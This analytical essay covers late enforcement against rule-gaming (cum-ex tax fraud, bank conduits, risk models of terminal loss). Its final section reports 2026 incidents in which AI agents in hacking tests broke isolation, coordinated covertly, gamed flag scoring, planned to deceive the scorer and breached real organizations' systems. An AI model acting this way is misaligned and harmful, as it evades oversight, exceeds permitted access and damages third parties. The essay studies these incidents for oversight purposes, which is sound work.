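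The quality of the evidence also differs. For cum-ex, *Schätzung des durch Cum/Ex-Geschäfte mit Leerverkäufen entstandenen Steuerschadens* (Spengel, Dutt and Vay, 2017) could draw on records that the inquiry had obtained from Clearstream, which settles share trades. For cum-cum, *Schätzung des durch Cum/Cum-Geschäfte entstandenen Steuerschadens* (Spengel and Peitzmeier, 2017) estimated a potential loss of €49 billion to €82 billion for 2001 to 2016. Spengel's later figure of €28.5 billion is much lower even though it covers more years, so the difference must come from the assumptions. The government replied in 2025 that there was no proof of the larger cum-cum losses.

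People also disagree about whether Germany has fully repaired its rules. Since 2016, investors have had to hold shares for a minimum period around the dividend date to get the tax credited, and the government knows of no cum-cum deals since the new rules took effect. In Insa Wrede's *Cum-Ex* (2025), Spengel said that the underlying loophole remains because Germany does not tax the fees for lending shares. Anne Brorhilker, formerly the leading cum-ex prosecutor, said that whistleblowers had testified in court that such schemes continue. The lack of new cases is only weak evidence that they have stopped, because cum-ex also ran for years before the authorities understood it. A duty to report dividend payments in detail starts in 2027 and should make such schemes easier to detect.

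### The conduits

Bank capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. If the rules require capital of 8 percent, a bank with $100 million in loans needs $8 million. A conduit was a company that a bank set up to hold such assets outside its own accounts. It typically bought loans and securities that would run for three to five years and financed them with commercial paper, debt that it had to repay within 30 days, so it had to keep finding buyers for new paper to pay off the old.

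Buyers considered the paper safe because the bank guaranteed it. American regulators required a bank that promised to cover defaults on the conduit's assets to hold as much capital as if it owned them. If the bank promised only to provide cash when buyers were temporarily scarce, it needed no capital until 2004, and a tenth of the normal amount afterwards. Banks drafted guarantees that qualified for this lower requirement but covered almost all the risk of default. The guarantee lapsed only when the assets were officially in default, and the banks defined default so that the paper would nearly always fall due first. After the 2004 change, a bank could bear the risk of $100 million in loans with $0.8 million of capital.

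Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that conduits held $1.3 trillion of assets by July 2007. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of commercial paper, slightly more than the bank's core capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits had issued $69 billion against capital of $31 billion.

Several patterns suggest that avoiding the capital rules was an important motive. Banks with less capital relative to their assets issued more of the commercial paper whose guarantees reduced their capital requirements, but no more of the other kinds. Spain and Portugal did not allow this reduction, and their banks sponsored no conduits. In the 2010 version of *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that managers may also have ignored the risks or relied on the government to rescue them. Those explanations could account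 for reckless lending in general, but they do not easily explain why banks chose the guarantees they did.

The authorities had noticed the problem long before the crisis. The energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to hide its debts, and after its bankruptcy in 2001 the board that sets American accounting standards reviewed them. The growth of conduits stalled while banks waited for the outcome. In December 2003 the board required banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. Four bank regulators had the information and the legal power to close the gap, but in July 2004 they chose to exempt conduit assets permanently from the main capital requirement and to apply only the one-tenth rate to the guarantees. The amount of paper outstanding doubled over the next three years.

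On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many buyers stopped renewing their paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

Under their guarantees, the banks had to pay for paper that nobody else would buy. Every investor with one of the main capital-saving guarantees was repaid in full, and only 2.5 percent of all conduit paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks therefore bore the fall in the value of the assets, and they held little capital against it. Acharya and colleagues put the banks' losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. Share prices support their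 account of who bore the risk. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its capital fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits.

The conduits were only one part of the crisis, and their direct losses were smaller than the output America lost in a single year afterwards. In October 2008, 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, Congress authorized $700 billion for a rescue program, of which the Treasury paid out about $444 billion. Because banks repaid more than they had received, the Congressional Budget Office later put the program's net cost at about $31 billion.

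That figure makes the rescue look cheaper than it was. Taxpayers took a risk for which a private investor would have demanded a much higher return, and the program did not include the rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The economist Deborah Lucas priced the risk in all the American rescues and estimated their direct cost at about $500 billion.

In January 2010, American regulators withdrew the exemption they had granted in 2004. The Dodd-Frank Act followed in July, almost nine years after Enron's failure exposed the problem. The act restricted banks' trading on their own account (the Volcker rule), imposed stricter supervision on the largest institutions, and created a bureau to protect borrowers and other consumers.

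### Whether damage teaches

The optimistic reading depends on overseers learning from each loss as well as on survival. The best-known statistical evidence that organizations learn from failure comes from Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated how an organization's chance of failure depended on its earlier successes and failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

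Organizations learned little from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. Desai concludes in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that organizations should study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a major failure.

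A statistical problem makes the rocket results less certain. Bennett and Snyder's *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) examines the common method of relating each result to the running totals of past successes and failures, and lists Madsen and Desai among those who used it. Between one failure and the next, the failure total stays the same while the success total rises, until the sequence ends in another failure. A high success total therefore appears to cause failure, even if the results are random. The calculation offsets this by making past failures appear to prevent new ones. When Bennett and Snyder applied the method to random data, in which no learning was possible, it showed strong learning from failure.

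Bennett and Snyder suggest looking only at the most recent attempts, and tried this on about 111,000 American liver transplants. If a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same center was slightly more likely to die within a day. They point out that this does not show that organizations cannot learn. Their test would also miss slow learning, such as a redesign after months of investigation, which is how engineers usually respond when a rocket explodes.

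Other evidence suggests that learning in rocketry is real but limited in scope. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, studied over 800 US and European missions and found that a family of rockets becomes more reliable as its operators gain experience and correct defects. Yet the worldwide failure rate per launch has stayed above 5 percent for about fifty years, probably in part because new designs and new operators keep entering the industry and make their own mistakes. All the studies also depend on organizations that were able to try again.

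In financial regulation, even a lesson that becomes law may not last. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors are numerous and poorly organized, while the financial industry is compact and well funded. A crisis angers the public enough for politicians to pass reforms over the industry's opposition. When attention fades, officials apply the new rules half-heartedly and legislators weaken them. Limits on dangerous lending are especially vulnerable because borrowers and employers like easy credit too.

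Six years later, Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, found that much of this had happened. Regulators had drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted any. They had relaxed the Volcker rule, and Congress had raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. By contrast, the main American laws passed after the crash of 1929 lasted about half a century before they began to erode seriously. European rules had also held up better, perhaps because no single party can win control of the European Union's institutions.

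Coffee does not regard every retreat as a failure to learn. He thinks that $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high, and that the rules left in 2018 were still better than those before the crisis. The legal scholar Roberta Romano describes almost the opposite problem in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She argues that legislators adopt badly designed rules in the panic after a crisis, and that American checks and balances then make those rules hard to repeal. Coffee and Romano disagree about how long reforms last, but on either account a crisis does not reliably produce good rules that last.

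### Why people put up with the delay

Society may have been patient with late enforcement because the losses were spread thinly, not only because they were recoverable. If cum-ex cost €10 billion, each person in Germany lost an average of about €120 over several years. Few people will campaign for years over €120, and most did not know that they had lost it. By contrast, Kai-Uwe Steck, Berger's former partner, estimated in court that he and Berger had each earned €50 million.

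Lobbying probably mattered too. Wrede reports that the finance industry has 442 registered lobbyists at the Bundestag, more than ten for each member of the finance committee. The American exemption of 2004 followed strong concern in the banking industry about the new accounting rules, but this does not prove that pressure from banks produced it. Lobbying explains little about Son of Boss, where the IRS condemned the scheme early and then struggled to find its users. The industry also does not always win. In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2016) found that small advocacy groups opposed the industry much more successfully than theories of business power predict.

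Inattention and a shortage of skilled staff caused much of the German delay. Tax officials refused nearly all of the fund manager's applications from 2011, before the reform of 2012 took effect. The defense lawyer quoted by IPE says that they approved few applications from American pension funds that year but had approved many more before 2010. Closer checks under the old law could apparently have stopped some of the losses. Brorhilker blames a lack of tax auditors and says that staff are moved to new jobs just as they become experts. She adds that agencies struggle even to exchange email, because one forbids encryption and another requires it. In 2025, the federal office that handles cum-ex penalties had filled only 27 of its 39 posts for this work, according to the German government.

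These explanations are compatible with the objection. Thinly spread losses, lobbying and inattention explain why overseers acted late and why the public accepted it, but not why anyone was still able to act. Late action required working courts, tax offices that still had their powers, and a solvent state.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The losses in all three cases were recoverable for the societies concerned. The 2008 crisis came closest to being an exception, and nobody can know what would have happened without the rescue. The United States suffered a worse collapse after 1929 and still wrote the banking and securities laws that Coffee admires. Germany's banking crisis of 1931 is a more worrying precedent, because it was one of several causes of the Nazis' rise to power, after which Germans could no longer correct their government by legal means. A financial loss can therefore help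 destroy the institutions needed to respond to it.

Recoverability was necessary for late enforcement to work, but that is true almost by definition. The three cases add little support to it, because anyone who looks for examples of late enforcement will find only societies that could still enforce their rules.

The cases are better evidence that being able to recover losses was not enough. In 2004 American regulators could have closed the gap in the capital rules but made it permanent instead. Hamburg had a claim against a solvent bank and was prepared to let it expire. Congress weakened parts of the Dodd-Frank Act within eight years. These overseers had time because the problems could be corrected later, but they also needed staff who understood the problems and a political reason to act.

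People could have tolerated the delay even if the losses had not been recoverable. The regulators who approved the exemption in 2004 had not first worked out that the country could survive a run on the conduits, and the German officials who paid cum-ex refunds had not first judged that the state could afford the loss. Neither group knew how large the losses would be. Lobbying, inattention and a lack of staff could delay enforcement just as long if the eventual loss were impossible to recover from.

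## How much delay a recoverable loss allows

Whether a delay is harmless or ruinous depends on how fast the damage grows and how much of it the system can absorb. A simple model makes this precise. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real tax authority, bank or AI system.

### Losses that build up

A system's reserve, R, is the total damage it can absorb before its loss becomes terminal. Damage accumulates throughout the enforcement lag, T, and the delay is tolerable if the total stays below R.

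If the gaming does L units of damage every year, the total after T years is L × T, and the longest tolerable lag is R/L. With L = 1 and R = 20, the overseer has 20 years. The Basel Committee took roughly eight years to propose a remedy for the banks' year-end behavior. A lag of eight years would do 8 units of damage here, which does not threaten the system.

Losses often grow, however, because other people copy a successful scheme. If the yearly loss starts at L and grows continuously at a rate g, the damage after T years is

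L(e^(gT) − 1)/g.

Setting this equal to R and solving for T gives the longest tolerable lag:

T = ln(1 + gR/L)/g.

A loss that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69. With the same starting loss and reserve, a lag of eight years now costs about 368 units, more than 18 times the reserve, and the longest tolerable lag is about 3.9 years. Slower growth gives results in between:

| Yearly loss doubles every | Cost of an eight-year lag | Longest tolerable lag |
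|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 20 years |
| 10 years | 11 | 12.5 years |
| 5 years | 15 | 9.6 years |
| 2 years | 43 | 6.0 years |
| 1 year | 368 | 3.9 years |

A larger reserve helps much less when losses grow quickly. Doubling the reserve from 20 to 40 gives the overseer another 20 years if the loss is constant, but slightly less than one more year if the loss doubles every year.

Fast growth also makes the early damage look reassuringly small. After two years of yearly doubling, the total is only 4.3 units, about a fifth of the reserve, and the current loss is 4 units a year. The reserve will run out in another 1.9 years, but an overseer who expected the loss to stay at 4 units a year would estimate almost four. Both the decision and the repair have to fit into those 1.9 years.

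### A reserve that refills

Many reserves refill, as when a state collects new taxes every year or a bank rebuilds its capital from profits. Suppose the reserve refills by *r* units a year, up to its original level. If the loss is constant and *r* is at least as large as L, the reserve never runs out and delay is tolerable indefinitely. The gaming still does harm, but the harm cannot accumulate until it becomes terminal. If *r* is smaller than L, the longest tolerable lag is R/(L − *r*), so refilling half a unit a year extends the tolerable lag from 20 years to 40.

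A fixed refill is little help against losses that keep growing. In the example of yearly doubling, refilling 2 units a year, twice the initial loss, extends the longest tolerable lag only from 3.9 to about 4.4 years. The reserve has to grow as well. If it grows in proportion to its size at a rate *h*, as the wealth of an economy might, delay is tolerable indefinitely only when

*h* − g ≥ L/R.

With L = 1 and R = 20, the reserve must grow at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the losses. This condition may explain much of society's experience with tax avoidance, where the yearly loss is small compared with the state's resources and both grow at similar, modest rates.

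The model treats the reserve as known, but overseers rarely know how much damage their system can take. The American regulators who exempted the conduits in 2004 did not. The model also assumes that damage doesn't affect the lag, but a loss that bankrupts the overseeing agency or destroys its records makes the next repair slower. Where damage falls can therefore matter more than its total. The Viking 1 lander was almost undamaged when its engineers lost the ability to correct it.

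### Sudden terminal losses

Some terminal losses happen all at once, and quick enforcement can't prevent a loss that comes before anyone has detected a problem. Suppose each round of gaming, damage, detection and correction carries a small chance *p* of a terminal loss. If the rounds are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 percent, the chance of surviving is about 61 percent for 50 rounds, 37 percent for 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent for 500 rounds.

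Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a general argument for precaution on this arithmetic. They use "ruin" to mean a terminal loss, such as the extinction of a species. Someone who accepts a small risk of ruin because it is a one-off will have the same reason to accept the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a real risk of it, and treat the harm as effectively infinite.

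The conclusion is too strong. Treating ruin as an infinite loss does not help policymakers choose when every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ruin. They still have to compare the probabilities. Ruin is also not inevitable if its probability falls fast enough from one round to the next.

Suppose the first round carries a 1 percent chance of a terminal loss, and the lesson of each round cuts the chance in the next by a fifth. The chances are then 1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on, and they add up to

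0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05,

however many rounds follow. The chance of surviving all of them is about 95 percent. Slower learning gives much less protection. If each lesson cuts the chance by only 2 percent, long-run survival falls to about 61 percent. If overseers manage the full cut of a fifth, but only after every eighth round, it is about 67 percent. Delay is therefore costly even when no single round does much damage, because the system goes through more rounds at the old level of risk.

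All of this holds only if lessons from small failures make terminal ones less likely. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, models a case in which they do. A growing fleet of aircraft carries software with one dangerous fault. Each time the fault causes a failure, engineers have a 10 percent chance of finding and removing it, so they can expect about ten failures before they succeed. Backup systems and pilots prevent all but one in 1,000 of these failures from causing an accident. The expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is therefore 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

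That figure assumes the airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the engineers have attempted a repair. If the aircraft keep flying, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 13 with a repair time of one month, to 17 with two months and to 21 with three. The same formula gives more than 75 for a repair time of one year, mainly because the fleet keeps growing in the meantime. Bishop acknowledges that certification bodies do not currently accept arguments of this kind, and that early passengers may bear more risk than later ones.

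Learning works in this model because the same fault causes both the harmless failures and the accident, so removing it prevents both. The engineers would have learned nothing from ten harmless failures about a second fault that had not yet caused one. Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, caution that repairs to machine-learning systems may move the chance of failure up and down without lasting improvement. Determining how far lessons from one AI failure apply to the next requires evidence that the arithmetic cannot provide.

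### What a clean record proves

An optimist might reply that the chance of a terminal round must be tiny, since societies have been through many rounds of gaming and survived them all. Surgeons face the same kind of inference when nobody has yet died from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for such cases. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

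After 50 rounds without a terminal loss, the chance of one could therefore still be about 6 percent per round. If it were 6 percent, a run of 50 clean rounds would occur about one time in twenty, so the record counts strongly against any higher chance. But the record is also compatible with a chance of 1 or 2 percent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean rounds, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

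The 6 percent is a limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations for the sake of caution may backfire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. With a 6 percent chance per round, for example, the chance of surviving another 50 rounds would be less than 5 percent, which is far too pessimistic a forecast from a perfect record. Someone who began by treating every possible value of the chance as equally likely would now put survival through another 50 rounds at 51/101, or about even.

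The longer the record, the further ahead this person can look. Things that have lasted longer tend to have longer futures. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that this tendency arises even when the danger per year is constant, provided that nobody knows what the constant is, because surviving makes high values of it less plausible.

Evidence from outside the record can justify more confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how much for self-driving vehicles, using the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's initial confidence. Suppose an assessor is 92 percent sure, from the design and testing of a simple vehicle, that its self-driving software will never cause an accident. After a period without accidents, the assessor can be about 95 percent confident that the next stretch of driving will also be accident-free, even if it is five times as long. Most of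 this confidence comes from the design and testing. Without such evidence, a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver.

The faster use grows, the shorter the future period a clean record can support. If the number of vehicles stays the same, two accident-free months support the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, one accident-free year supports only about another year and a half, because each future month involves more driving. Extending the calculation to a fleet that doubles every year gives a limit of about 2.6 more years, however long the clean record. A clean record alone may therefore never justify long-term trust in a technology whose use is spreading quickly.

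Changed conditions weaken the evidence further. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises an assessor's confidence in its safety only from 84.4 to about 89.9 percent, even though the earlier setting was harder. Further scenarios from the earlier setting add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about how well the old evidence applies to the new setting.

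### The survivorship problem

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on humanity's record understate the worst risks, because only a civilization that survived can look back on its record. Suppose a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption with survivors. People exist at the end of 55 histories, and only 5 of those histories, or one in eleven, include an eruption. People who took one in eleven as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

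The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For an event that would certainly cause extinction, Ćirković and colleagues say that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. Some physicists inferred that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than colliders can produce. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be around to notice if such collisions had destroyed the Earth. Taleb and colleagues make a similar inference when they treat natural variation as practically free of the risk of ruin because life has survived it for over 3 billion years.

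Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the supposed bias. He imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have chosen only survivors whatever its effects. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet and found, many years later, that all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is evidence too, and that Ćirković and colleagues leave it out.

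The volcano example shows how the two effects cancel out. Suppose that humanity has survived 50 periods and finds eruptions in about one in eleven of them. If the true chance of an eruption were 50 percent per period, survivors would expect to find about this frequency, but the probability of surviving all 50 periods would be about one in ten trillion. If the true chance were one in eleven, the probability of surviving would be about 1.4 percent. Survival is such strong evidence for the lower figure that the evidence as a whole points to a true chance close to the observed frequency. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had raised a related objection.

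Thomas seems to have the better argument, although it depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. But this does not help the optimist much. If survivorship causes no bias, 50 clean rounds are ordinary evidence, which is still consistent with a 6 percent risk per round. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the record is even weaker evidence. Thomas also notes that people have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe arising from technologies that do not yet exist.

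Another reply is that failed firms and states leave witnesses, even if failed civilizations do not. Creditors studied Lehman Brothers after its collapse, and historians outside Germany could study the end of the Weimar Republic while the Nazis were still in power. Ćirković and colleagues accept the principle behind this reply, since they think evidence from elsewhere reduces the bias. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed the observers.

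For firms and states, researchers can avoid the problem as the second researcher in Thomas's example does, by listing every bank or government that existed in some year and following all of them, including those that failed. Selecting only cases of late but successful enforcement, as a history of tax loopholes tends to do, is like seeking out centenarians. A complete list would show how often gaming destroys a firm or a state, but not how often it destroys a whole civilization, because there is only one to observe.

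### Independent rounds

The weakest assumption behind these figures is that disasters in different rounds are independent. The rounds share causes, so the true risk can be lower or higher.

The risk over many rounds is lower if the uncertainty is mainly about whether gaming can cause a terminal loss at all. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it never can and a 10 percent chance that every round carries a 10 percent risk of one. The average risk in the first round is still 1 percent, but the chance of surviving 50 rounds is about 90 percent instead of 61 percent. If gaming can cause a terminal loss, the loss would probably come early.

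The software engineer Strigini (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that doubts about an assessment can matter more than its result. If 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10 percent have one every hundred flights, a passenger on a new model has about a one in a thousand chance of an accident, and almost all of that risk comes from the unsafe models. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments proved badly wrong.

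The risk is higher if each round is more dangerous than the last, as might happen when the systems doing the gaming become more capable. If the chance of a terminal loss starts at 1 percent and rises by a twentieth of its value each round, the chance of surviving 50 rounds falls to about 12 percent. A constant rate can be a poor guess even where data are plentiful. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdraws an earlier hypothesis that AI agents are equally likely to fail at every stage of a task. Researchers can collect thousands of examples of such ordinary task failures, but none of a terminal loss for humanity.

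Failures can also come in clusters. A self-driving car may go a long time without a mistake, then make several in a row when the weather suddenly changes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that in some circumstances a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a perfect record may come from a single run of favorable conditions, while a few isolated failures suggest that one mistake does not set off many others.

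Banking had a record of this kind before 2008. Economic data since the 1980s had been so stable that economists called the period the "great moderation". Taleb and colleagues argue that the calm hid how dependent financial firms had become on one another and misled people who relied on the statistics. The twenty quiet years had not tested what would happen when many firms got into trouble together, so they were not twenty separate pieces of evidence that the system was safe.

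## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about detection and repair

During security tests in 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems. (An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Both companies later published timelines, so each incident can count as one round, with dates that show how long detection, decision and repair took.

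### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models can attack software. To pass an exercise, an agent has to exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards used in its public products and relied on sealed test environments to contain the agents. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

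According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

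OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to game any exercise by producing its flag without solving it. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag as well, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

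The breach lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI stated in its August technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level control in several parts of the network. They also copied private code and some private data, and put part of the data where anyone could download it.

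The damage was small for such deep access, partly because the agents were cautious. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered failed. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes.

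### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had two months of warnings. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By late May, agents had also gained unauthorized internet access, and an internal team had noticed the messages and some of that access. On June 26, agents took administrator-level control of the service that carried their messages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the hacking exercises, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

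The agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. This also wiped the agents' messages, but only as a side effect, because the managers handling the outage did not yet understand that agents were coordinating. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

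In June, detection took about a day, and the decision to let the test continue caused the delay. American bank regulators made a similar choice in 2004, when they knew about the conduits and exempted them. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and writes in the summary it published the same day that they should have.

The delay may also have made the next round worse. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when its agents could use the first message board and the internet. The company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had shared data through improvised channels more and more often as training went on, and that training had reinforced the habit. In the model of repeated rounds, slow correction was harmful because the system went through more rounds at the old level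 of risk, but here the level of risk itself probably rose while OpenAI waited.

OpenAI already had software that flags misconduct in a model's written reasoning, but it was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on June 27.

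### When OpenAI noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, explains that software using a language model to sort security warnings picked out the attack. The company's staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked stolen credentials and informed law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. The commercial AI models they first tried for the investigation refused to help because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to a freely available model on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

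On July 25, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave the first detailed account of OpenAI's side. According to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realize that its own agent was behind the hack. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it, Hugging Face had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

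OpenAI's own timeline, published a month later, supports the main point. Its agents reached the internet on July 8, a security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, and on July 20 the company connected its agents to the breach. The timeline differs from the Reuters story in one detail, which is when the two companies first communicated about the hack. Reuters reported that this happened on or around July 20, but OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether the breach had exposed its own data.

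The alert on July 19 came from agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. That day, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster, partly by using key material that earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later, and perhaps only from Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

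Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the public account of its response rests on the company's reports and on anonymous sources. A later case gives some reason to be cautious about relying on voluntary disclosure. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed another attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

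### Anthropic's intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

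These models were looking for flags in exercises built by an outside partner. A configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of anything. The models were told there was no internet access and were given no limits on where to search. The intrusions are less clear examples of gaming because attacking a target was the assigned task.

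Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the public registry's automatic defenses removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

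In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In a September assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, although Anthropic was again relying on AI to detect misconduct by AI.

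Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and has not found a single cause in the models' training.

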